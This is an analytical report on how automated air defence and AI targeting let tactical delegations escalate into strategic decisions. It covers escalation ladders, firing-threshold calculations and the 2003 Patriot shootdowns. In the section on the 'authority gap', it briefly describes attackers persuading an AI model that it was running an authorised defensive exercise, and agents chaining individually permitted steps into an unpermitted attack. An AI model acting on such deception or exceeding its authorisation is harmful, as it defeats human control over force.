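# How automated tactical military decisions become strategic ones

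## What does it mean for a tactical delegation to become a strategic decision?

A tactical decision in war concerns one engagement, such as whether to fire at a particular radar track, while a strategic decision concerns whether a state fights, against whom and at what intensity. Political leaders are supposed to make the strategic decisions and leave the tactical ones to commanders, crews and, increasingly, machines. That arrangement works only while the effects of tactical decisions stay limited to the engagement. A crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft, or an automated network defence that strikes back at the wrong country, can put its government into a confrontation that its political leaders did not choose.

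Air defence crews have worked for decades with systems that can fire without waiting for approval, so the problem is older than today's AI. The spread of AI into targeting has made it more pressing. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

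### Levels of war and the authority to fire

Military doctrine puts an operational level between the tactical and the strategic. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, it is the level at which commanders plan and run campaigns to reach strategic objectives in a theatre. Destroying one missile launcher is tactical, wearing down a region's air defences over three weeks is operational, and going to war over the region is strategic. Doctrine sorts decisions into these levels by their purpose and by who ought to make them, not by their consequences, so a lieutenant's choice can sometimes matter more politically than a general's.

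A tactical delegation becomes a strategic decision when the act, or the setting behind it, settles or nearly settles a question that leaders believed was still theirs to decide. This is a stronger claim than saying that the act had a strategic effect. A shootdown, for example, may shock another government and still leave leaders on both sides free to apologise, negotiate or do nothing.

Political control reaches the crew partly through engagement authority, the right of a named commander or crew to order fire on a target. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on doctrine, lists it alongside the authorities to identify a track and to commit a weapon against it. In an American joint force, an area air defence commander uses these authorities to control the battle and may pass them to regional or sector commanders. The Air Force advises delegating them to the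 lowest practical level. Such delegation is routine and deliberate, and on paper it is bounded by the rules, the defence plan and conditions that the area commander sets according to the threat and the complexity of the engagements.

Rules of engagement set many of the bounds. American military lawyers define them in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which US forces start or continue combat. The president and the secretary of defense use them to guide units in the field and to help control the transition from peace to combat. NATO's political body, the North Atlantic Council, authorises the alliance's rules. Commanders at any level may request a change, but only the council can grant it. NATO's rules also regulate conduct that others might see as provocative, so their drafters plainly considered escalation.

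Self-defence is a large exception to this scheme. NATO recognises an inherent right of individuals and units to defend themselves against an attack or an imminent attack, and its rules of engagement do not limit that right. Nations interpret self-defence differently, and a crew may have to judge in seconds, from a screen, whether an attack is imminent.

### Humans in and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop does not act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted, confused or cut off, only the second system will fire.

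DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should stop using the labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to evaluate AI, partly because which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping speed and distance. The same ambiguity applies to uncrewed aircraft that take general directions from a pilot nearby and work out the rest. One might call that pilot in the loop or on it, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

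Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people also disagree about what "autonomous weapon system" means, despite the Pentagon's definition. That definition, as Human Rights Watch (2023) set it out, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

Michael Horowitz, writing in War on the Rocks in May 2025, objects for a different reason that talk of loops suggests continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. He would rather speak of the judgement a person exercises in authorising force before the weapon is launched. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that on-the-loop supervision after launch becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because operators have little time and tend to accept what the machine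 presents (automation bias). That is probably too sweeping, since "on the loop" covers supervisors with ten minutes to intervene as well as those with ten seconds.

### What an order grants and what a system can do

De facto delegation occurs when a system or a subordinate exercises authority that nobody formally granted. Analysts can identify it by comparing what an order permits with what the system can finish before anyone can intervene.

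Suppose a commander allows a battery to fire on incoming missiles but keeps every decision about aircraft at headquarters. The battery is in automatic mode, so it fires unless its crew stops it. An aircraft appears, and the software classifies it as a missile. The battery will launch in eight seconds, but the crew needs fifteen to notice the track, doubt the classification and press the stop control. (The figures are illustrative.) While that mode is on, the battery can fire on aircraft, even though the commander expressly withheld that power. More generally, a person has a real veto only if there is enough time to notice the problem, judge it and stop the system before it does something irreversible.

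Burak Oktenli, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this mismatch the authority gap. It lies between the authority a commander holds and the authority that a fielded system exercises in the seconds before anyone can step in. He traces it to three features of operations at machine speed:

- Review takes time. If the system acts by default and the human review comes too late, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision."
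- Harm can build up from harmless-looking steps. An autonomous agent may move, scan and open things, each of which a rule permits, while the sequence amounts to an attack that no rule permits. A check on each step in isolation will miss it.
- An adversary can manipulate the system's own restraint. In a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, the attackers convinced a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise.

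Oktenli goes further and argues that any action a system completes before a human can intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. This seems too strong. A commander who switches on automatic mode against a missile barrage has authorised those interceptions, knowing that nobody will review each one. This is the sort of prior judgement Horowitz has in mind. Authority is missing in the cases that the commander did not foresee, or would have refused if asked. These cases are fewer, but they include the misidentified airliner and the retaliation against the wrong network, which are the ones most likely to matter to a government.

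### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A threshold is a limit whose crossing an opponent treats as a change in the kind of conflict. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish three kinds of escalation in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). They had the path to nuclear use in mind, but the distinctions work just as well lower down:

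| Kind | SIPRI's definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | The state intends the escalation | A government orders the downing of a drone to show resolve |
| Inadvertent | The state did not anticipate that its action would escalate the conflict, probably because the action crossed a rival's threshold | A crew correctly identifies and downs a drone, and the rival treats this as the opening of hostilities |
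| Accidental | The escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised action | A crew takes an airliner for a bomber |

Automated fire is hard to classify under this scheme. When a battery in automatic mode fires within its settings at something its commander would have spared, no person made a mistake at that moment and, formally, nobody broke an order. The relevant intention was formed hours or weeks earlier and concerned a whole class of targets. A workable rule is to call any escalation accidental if the system misidentified the target, and inadvertent if it identified the target correctly and only the opponent's reaction came as a surprise.

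Better sensors and identification should reduce accidents, but even a perfectly accurate system can start an inadvertent escalation by crossing a threshold that nobody on the firing side knew existed.

### Three routes from the tactical to the strategic

**A single act crosses a threshold.** In an example from SIPRI, a state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Strategists often picture such thresholds as rungs on a ladder. How far an act escalates the conflict depends on how the opponent interprets it, and the attacker may have had limited aims. Escalation by this route is therefore never purely mechanical, because someone on the other side has to react and may choose not to.

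**A setting chosen in advance fixes the response to a whole class of events, including events that the person who chose it never imagined.** During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, in large part because of how people had set up the system beforehand. These were cases of fratricide, or mistaken attacks on friendly forces, and they did not widen the war, but shooting down a neutral country's aircraft in the same way might have. Annett and Giordano (2026) observe in *Losing the Loop* that as autonomy grows, human authority moves to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, and spreads across designers, commanders and operators until it is hard to say whose decision an outcome was. In the extreme case, a government that approves automatic retaliation against the apparent source of an attack has already decided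 to fight whoever appears to be the source.

**Machine-supplied information or tempo narrows leaders' choices.** A minister with four minutes and a ranked list of three military responses will probably pick one of the three, even if a telephone call to the other capital would have been better. The leader still formally decides, and nobody has delegated anything. But the ranking and framing of information constrain independent judgement, as Annett and Giordano argue, and a fast tempo leaves less time for doubt. SIPRI likewise sees less danger in removing people from the process than in taking away the conditions they need to contribute to it. This route is the hardest to demonstrate, because human staffs have always filtered what leaders see, and showing that a machine changed a decision would require knowing what the leader would have done without it.

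The routes can also combine. For example, an automated interception may cross a threshold, and machine-speed reporting of it may then leave leaders on both sides with minutes to respond.

### Why armed forces delegate anyway

The case for delegation is strong, and in some situations close to overwhelming, partly because missiles leave crews so little time to respond. A missile that travels one kilometre a second, and that a radar first detects at 60 kilometres, arrives in a minute. If a crew needs 15 seconds to assess each incoming missile, it can deal with four in that minute, so an attacker who sends ten together will get several through. Asking headquarters about each one would slow the crew further. The U.S. Air Force expects small drones, loitering munitions (which circle before they strike) and hypersonic weapons to put more strain on its air defences, and warns that coordination among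 agencies at home can delay a response.

American policy allows this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires very senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Its exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms and staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the systems engage objects and not people.

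Jamming is another reason to give weapons autonomy, because an enemy may cut the link between an operator and a weapon, and a weapon that needs permission is then useless. SIPRI notes that autonomy is particularly valuable in electronic warfare for this reason, and Horowitz makes a similar point about fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. But Human Rights Watch points out that the Pentagon's own list of reasons why an autonomous weapon might fail includes degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The conditions that make autonomy most useful also make it more likely to go wrong, and may leave nobody able to call the weapon back.

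A tactical delegation can become a strategic decision without any automation. NATO teaches mission command, which combines centralised intent with decentralised execution and expects subordinates to take calculated risks. A ship's captain who misreads an approaching aircraft and fires in self-defence can cause the same crisis as a battery in automatic mode. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore treat a shared understanding of authorities, up and down the chain of command, as key to mission command.

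Still, a captain can hesitate, ask for guidance or sense that something is wrong. A battery in automatic mode holds fire only if its designers programmed it to do so in that situation or its crew stops it in time. A faulty setting can also be present in every battery configured the same way, whereas a captain's misjudgement happens on one ship.

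## How can one engagement move a conflict up the escalation ladder?

A missile that destroys an aircraft does the same physical damage whether a captain or a battery in automatic mode launched it, but its political effect can range from almost nothing to a war. Cold War strategists worked out most of the theory of how small acts of force lead to large ones. They were thinking mainly of nuclear weapons, but much of their work applies to a single air defence engagement.

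### Kahn's ladder and its firebreaks

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out a ladder of 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). On the lowest, "ostensible crisis", neither side takes the other's demands seriously, as The Harvard Crimson (1965) explained in its review. On the highest, "spasm war", a nation fires its entire arsenal. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next:

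| Rungs | Group | Threshold at its upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Central sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | None |

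("Central" refers to the superpowers' homelands.)

Strategists also call such a threshold a firebreak, after the strips that foresters clear to stop a fire from spreading. The Pentagon official Alain Enthoven used the word for the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, a line that both sides could recognise and agree on if they wanted to. Kahn thought no other line in war was as clear or as easy to define, according to extracts published by the Hudson Institute. But he expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to weaken it, and thought uncontrolled escalation was more likely after a second or third use than after the first.

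An air defence crew works near the bottom of this ladder, where it is least exact. Shooting down one aircraft could be one of the "harassing acts of violence" on rung 8, part of a "dramatic military confrontation" on rung 9, or one event among thousands in the large conventional war on rung 12. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the U.S. Air Force, notes that few of Kahn's rungs involve purely conventional force, while more than half involve nuclear weapons. A conflict can also escalate in ways the ladder does not show. In RAND's terms, escalation is horizontal when the fighting spreads to new territory, and political when a state adopts more extreme aims or drops restraints that had protected civilians.

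### Why adversaries stop where they do

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why firebreaks hold. Enemies who cannot negotiate openly must settle on limits that each expects the other to notice. These limits have to be conspicuous, so they tend to be differences of kind rather than degree. In Korea the United States used no atomic weapons, and Schelling doubted that the two sides could have settled on a rule allowing small ones. In Indochina it gave the French equipment but no troops, because once some troops are sent, there is no obvious limit on how many can follow. Adversaries respect these limits partly because they fear that if they break one, they will not find another in time.

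On this account, the number of missiles a battery fires matters less than whether a shot is the first of its kind, such as the first across a border or the first at a crewed aircraft. An article in The Forge, an Australian military publication, describes a sequence of such firsts in February 2018. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that entered Israeli airspace from Syria, then struck the airbase that launched it. During the raid, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel hit Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus in response, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened.

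The article argues that governments are tempted to take risks with drones that they would not take with crewed aircraft. That is plausible, but applying it to this case requires guessing what Iranian leaders were thinking. Israel's leaders chose to strike the airbase because they judged that shooting down one drone would not deter the next. The interception did not compel that strike or anything else that followed.

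### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also explained how a state can threaten a war that it would never deliberately start. It can create a risk that war will happen anyway, through an accident, a false alarm or a subordinate's panic. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the state making the threat does not fully control the final decision. He compared the Western forces in Europe to a row of trip wires, any of which might or might not set off a general war when touched. The further an enemy advanced, the more likely general war became on any given day. A battery in automatic mode on a disputed border is close to a literal trip wire, because an intruder can set it off without anyone deciding to fire.

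Schelling worked out how large such a risk ought to be. Suppose an opponent gains 1 by intruding unpunished and loses X if the defender's threat goes off. If it goes off with probability π, intruding yields (1 − π) − πX on average. The threat therefore deters only if

π > 1 / (1 + X).

The defender gains 1 if the opponent stays away, and loses Y if the threat goes off. The trouble is that it may go off even when the opponent complies. Schelling compared this to a watchdog whose readiness to bite innocent passers-by rises with its readiness to bite intruders. If the accidental risk is *a* times π, the defender comes out ahead only if (1 − *a*π) − *a*πY > 0, or

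π < 1 / [*a*(1 + Y)].

For example, if X = 99 and Y = 999, the threat needs a probability above 1% to deter anyone. It is then worth making only if the battery is less than a tenth as likely to fire on a harmless aircraft as on an intruder (*a* < 0.1). A battery that is poor at telling harmless aircraft from intruders is therefore a bad deterrent, even for a government willing to run risks.

Schelling was mostly describing leaders who create the risk of war on purpose, but he noted that the risk may exist whether or not they realise it. A government that leaves its batteries in automatic mode during a crisis may be making a threat without knowing it. Avoiding war so far would not show that the practice was safe. If each wrongful shot carried an independent 2% chance of starting a war, 35 of them would carry about a 50% chance.

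*Conflicts that leave something to chance*, which builds a formal model on Schelling's idea, finds that the risk of inadvertent nuclear war can reduce the conventional forces a state needs to deter a challenger, because it makes any war worse for the challenger. In other circumstances, the risk increases the forces the state needs.

### Ordinary operations that endanger nuclear forces

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, described how a conventional war could become nuclear without an accident or a leader who wants to escalate, first in *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (1982) and then in the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet air defence radars and hunted submarines in the Arctic, both normal military tasks. But losing the radars would have weakened Moscow's warning of a nuclear attack, and some of the submarines carried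 the missiles it would have used to retaliate. According to RAND's summary of the argument, Soviet leaders might have feared that they would soon be helpless against an American first strike, and used nuclear weapons while they still could. Posen recalled in a CIMSEC interview, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, that he had been concerned Moscow would see conventional strikes on its missile submarines as the first phase of a nuclear attack.

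A pilot who destroys a radar guiding missiles towards his aircraft has made a sound tactical decision. Two hundred such decisions may blind a nuclear power, even though nobody chose to do so.

When conventional and nuclear forces share bases, launchers, sensors or command systems, an attack on one can damage the other. Analysts now call this entanglement. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, according to SIPRI. Acton (2018) reports that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, and that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could "generate nuclear use-or-lose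 pressures", in a passage quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes two hypothetical ways automation could make entanglement more dangerous. Military staff normally check how a plan of attack would affect the enemy's nuclear forces, but planning software trained on incomplete data might give those effects too little weight. An autonomous weapon might also hit a nuclear launcher by mistake, and an adversary on high alert could take this for the start of a pre-emptive attack.

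Kroenig and Massa, analysts at the Atlantic Council, are sceptical of the whole theory. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, since a state whose nuclear forces are under attack has many better choices than starting a nuclear war. They add that states have often used dual-capable weapons without nuclear escalation. That record is a good reason to think the risk from any one strike is small, but it is weaker evidence about a war in which one nuclear power steadily destroys another's radars and submarines, because no such war has taken place.

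### The opponent's perception decides the rung

Posen's radars illustrate RAND's general point that escalation thresholds "exist in the minds of the actors". In RAND's clearest example, from Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles to attack an air defence target purely because the missiles suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that conflict before, saw their use as a major escalation.

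Governments can misjudge a threshold even when the other side tries to signal it. Chinese records suggest that Beijing's threshold for entering the Korean War in 1950 was the 38th parallel. China entered the war as United Nations forces approached the Yalu river, much further north on its border with North Korea, and historians long assumed that this approach had provoked it. Beijing had tried to convey that it would intervene, but too subtly for Washington to understand.

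The same difficulty arises with a single radar track. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying towards a naval base at 800 kilometres an hour, and does not answer an IFF signal (identification friend or foe, a radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves). A battery shoots it down. What happens next depends on facts that are not on the screen:

- **Open war.** The two countries have been fighting for three weeks, and the aircraft is an enemy bomber. The enemy lost six the day before. The conflict stays on the same rung.
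- **A crisis in which nobody has fired.** The aircraft is the rival's reconnaissance plane, with two people on board. Its government now has to decide whether a war has begun, as Washington did after the loss of a U-2 over Cuba in 1962.
- **A war with a neutral power watching.** The aircraft belongs to a nuclear-armed third country that is monitoring the fighting. The shot may bring that country into the war, which would be horizontal escalation.

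The other side also has to judge how much the presence or absence of a crew matters. When Iran shot down an uncrewed American Global Hawk in 2019, its leaders reportedly expected the loss of a drone to change little. According to The Forge, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

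Engineers could give a battery more political context, such as flight plans, a list of neutral aircraft and a setting for war or peace, which would help it tell many of these cases apart. But someone would have to update the setting as quickly as the politics change, and a ceasefire can begin overnight. A harder problem is that a government may not know its own threshold for escalation until something crosses it, and better sensors cannot reveal a decision that the opponent's leaders have not yet made. RAND notes that even American analysts cannot predict with certainty how their own government would respond to an attack on its satellites.

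### The price of escalation in a firing rule

A crew, or the people who program a battery, must nevertheless decide how certain is certain enough. One way is to compare expected losses. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, L_wrong the loss from shooting down something harmless, and L_miss the loss from failing to fire at a real attacker. Firing costs (1 − p) × L_wrong on average, while holding fire costs p × L_miss. Firing is better when

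(1 − p) × L_wrong < p × L_miss,

which rearranges to

**p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss).**

Suppose a miss costs 10 units and a wrongful shot costs 5. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) The battery should then fire whenever p exceeds 5/15, or 0.33. Now suppose that a wrongful shot also has a 2% chance of starting a war, and that the war would cost 10,000 units. This adds 200 to L_wrong, and the threshold rises to 205/215, or 0.95. Smaller chances of war also have large effects:

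| Chance that a wrongful shot starts a war | L_wrong | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 0.60 |
| 0.5% | 55 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 205 | 0.95 |

Most of the increase comes from the first half of one per cent in the chance of war, and nobody can estimate that chance that precisely. Kahn conceded that, in crises in general, "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong."

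Anyone who sets a firing threshold still gives escalation a weight, knowingly or not. Suppose an engineer chooses 0.80 because it performed well in trials. Since 0.80/0.20 is 4, this threshold implies that a wrongful shot is four times as bad as a miss, or 40 units in the example. The aircraft and its crew account for 5 of these. The other 35 are the weight given to escalation, equivalent to a 0.35% chance of the war. In the same example, a threshold of 0.33 would give escalation no weight. The engineer may never have considered war when choosing the threshold, and the minister responsible may never have seen the number.

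The political setting also changes p. Suppose an attacker is 20 times more likely than a harmless aircraft to produce a certain radar picture. Then p is about 0.95 if half the unidentified aircraft in the area are attackers, but about 0.02 if only one in a thousand is. If a classification score ignores this difference, a battery that treats the score as p will fire far too readily in peacetime.

The rule leaves out a third option, waiting. A crew with two minutes to spare can radio the aircraft or ask a fighter to look at it, and that extra time may help more than any adjustment to the threshold.

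### Holding fire can escalate a conflict too

At a firing threshold of 0.95, a crew that is 90% sure it is under attack must hold its fire. Few commanders would accept that while missiles were landing, both because of the casualties and because a government that loses a crowded barracks to a missile may come under more pressure to retaliate than one that loses a stray aircraft.

RAND recounts a case from 1940 in which an attack that got through contributed to escalation. On 24 August, a small force of German bombers hit London by accident. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its months-long bombing of British cities. If British defences had stopped those few bombers, they would have removed one cause of the Blitz, although Germany might well have bombed the cities anyway.

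The firing rule can account for this if L_miss also includes a chance of war. If a successful attack also has a 2% chance of starting the 10,000-unit war, L_miss rises to 210 and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.49. If the chance is 10%, the threshold falls to 0.17, which is lower than when the calculation left out escalation. The danger of escalation is therefore a reason for restraint in some settings and for firing early in others. It favours restraint most clearly where harmless traffic is common and the defended site can withstand a hit.

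### Escalation is less orderly than a ladder

In 1960, Kahn wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. According to Prospect, the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, which led Kahn to the ladder. He called it a "methodological device" and wrote that no path up it was inevitable. But a numbered ladder implies that everyone agrees on the order of the rungs and that leaders climb them on purpose.

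RAND disputes both assumptions. For example, it is unclear whether the first conventional bombing of a city is more or less escalatory than the first gas attack on soldiers. Because people can't climb a ladder by accident, RAND prefers the image of people crossing a steep ravine, where a slip takes them down towards greater violence. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* adds that escalation can be unexpectedly slippery in some places and rigid in others. Arms Control Wonk (2009) also faults the Cold War literature for relying on rational choice, since people might not choose rationally once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

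The ravine seems a better image than the ladder for a mistaken shootdown, since nobody involved has decided to escalate. It also shows a weakness in the firing rule, which treats the chance of war as fixed at the moment of firing, when that chance depends on what both governments do over the following hours. A wrongful shot might carry a 0.1% chance of war if the two leaders can speak and one of them apologises quickly, but a 10% chance if the other government first hears of it in a report that an attack has begun.

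## How do air defence systems fire on targets nobody meant to attack?

Before firing, an air defence crew has to judge how likely the target is to be hostile, and weigh the harm of a wrongful shot against the harm of letting an attack through. In a modern battery, that judgement starts with software that sorts radar tracks into aircraft, missiles and other objects. If the software misclassifies a track, the crew may have a minute or less to notice, and most of what it can check is on the same screen. The best evidence on how these errors lead to wrongful shots comes from friendly fire, because investigators can examine the launcher and the wreckage and interview witnesses from both sides. They can rarely do this after a clash between enemies.

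### From radar track to launch

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Its operators work in a van called the engagement control station. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these stations, and an Air Force authority above it grants permission to engage. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with such systems to describe how an engagement unfolds. In slightly more detail than he gives, the steps are:

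1. **Detection.** The radar picks up an object, and the computer starts a track of its position, speed and heading.
2. **Classification.** Software compares the track with stored criteria for each type of target, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself.
3. **Identification.** The battery sends an IFF signal. The crew adds whatever it knows from outside, such as reports from other units, and applies the rules of engagement.
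4. **Decision.** In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot. In automatic mode, an operator can only stop it.
5. **Launch.** A launcher at "ready" can fire. A launcher on "standby" cannot.
6. **Abort.** An operator can still call off the missile in flight, if there is time.

The first three steps give the crew the same picture in either mode. A wrong classification therefore reaches the crew whether it must approve each shot (in the loop) or supervises the system and can stop a shot (on the loop).

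A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard's radar detected there during a nuclear war would have been a legitimate target. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where friendly jets, airliners and missiles mix. Hawley's early studies found the automatic logic too "brittle" for this, unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army initially told units not to use the mode. It also had few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without stopping it altogether.

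Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives commanders finer control. They decide in advance what the system may do when a track meets certain conditions, such as a particular speed, height, course or IFF reply. A captain expecting cruise missiles might let the ship fire without further approval at anything very low and fast that is heading straight for it, and require approval for everything else. In its most automated mode, Aegis can handle the whole sequence from tracking to firing, as Ding notes in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Commanders can therefore delegate more or less depending on the threat. But the conditions depend on predictions of how hostile and friendly aircraft will appear to the system, and a friendly pilot who does something unexpected may meet the conditions for firing.

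### Missiles that were not there

The US Army first used Patriot's automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each interception. In the first days of the air war, soldiers in Patriot units had no role in deciding whether to fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Stray signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars entered the Patriot radars, partly through their unshielded backs, and the software classified some of them as incoming missiles. Reports differ on whether Patriots fired 22 or 24 missiles at these false targets.

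The false targets began on 18 January, two days before Iraq's first real missile attack on the Kuwait theatre. The Army credited one battery with its first successful Scud interception on the 18th, although there had been no Scud.

Units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire, while engineers corrected the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the radars. The department found no cases of units firing on false targets after 23 January and presumes that the technical fixes were responsible. Because the changes overlapped, it is hard to tell how much the switch to manual mode contributed.

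None of these launches hit a friendly aircraft, although Hawley heard accounts of close calls. He recalls that the Army came out of the war complacent about Patriot and increasingly reliant on its automatic mode. He warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him he had predicted everything that happened.

### The British Tornado

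In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's role was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its screen for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors, most of which were in place before the aircraft appeared on the screen.

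One factor was the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. They were very broad because programmers had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the battery. The Tornado's equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented the misclassification. The coalition also used a simpler unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

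The battery was also operating autonomously, in the military sense of being cut off from its headquarters. Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could contact their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

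A person did decide to fire. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had acted within its rules and found no negligence.

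That finding is probably right, and it exposes a problem with the rules. They allowed a crew to fire in self-defence at a missile aimed at its battery, but gave Patriot no general role in fighting aircraft. The software's classification of an object therefore also determined whether the crew had the authority to shoot. Because the classification criteria were broad enough to label some aircraft as missiles, they gave crews back part of the authority over aircraft that commanders had withheld.

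### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard was simple and quick to introduce. It also meant that a launcher returned to ready would fire at any track the software had already classified as a missile, because the system was still in automatic mode.

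On 2 April 2003 two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated it as one. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. According to a military summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

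The two batteries' reports may have had a common cause, which would make them weaker evidence than two independent reports. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, shows how two similar radars in the same mode can generate a "ghost target" when they follow one aircraft, and Ding gives a similar explanation. If that is what happened, the second battery agreed partly because of the fault, and its agreement should have given the crews little more confidence in the track.

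The tactical director at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the predicted position of a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

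According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted news story, the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and violated proper procedures in doing so. This wording fits Hawley's account better than The Washington Post's report that the centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire.

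An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. White's father said the missiles took less than ten seconds to reach the aircraft. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, reject a classification that two batteries and his own staff had accepted, and abort the missile. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

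The Air Force responded by withdrawing all engagement authority from Patriot units, even in self-defence. This removed the risk of another mistaken launch, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view it also took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Engineers later replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so preparing a launcher no longer causes it to fire.

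### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

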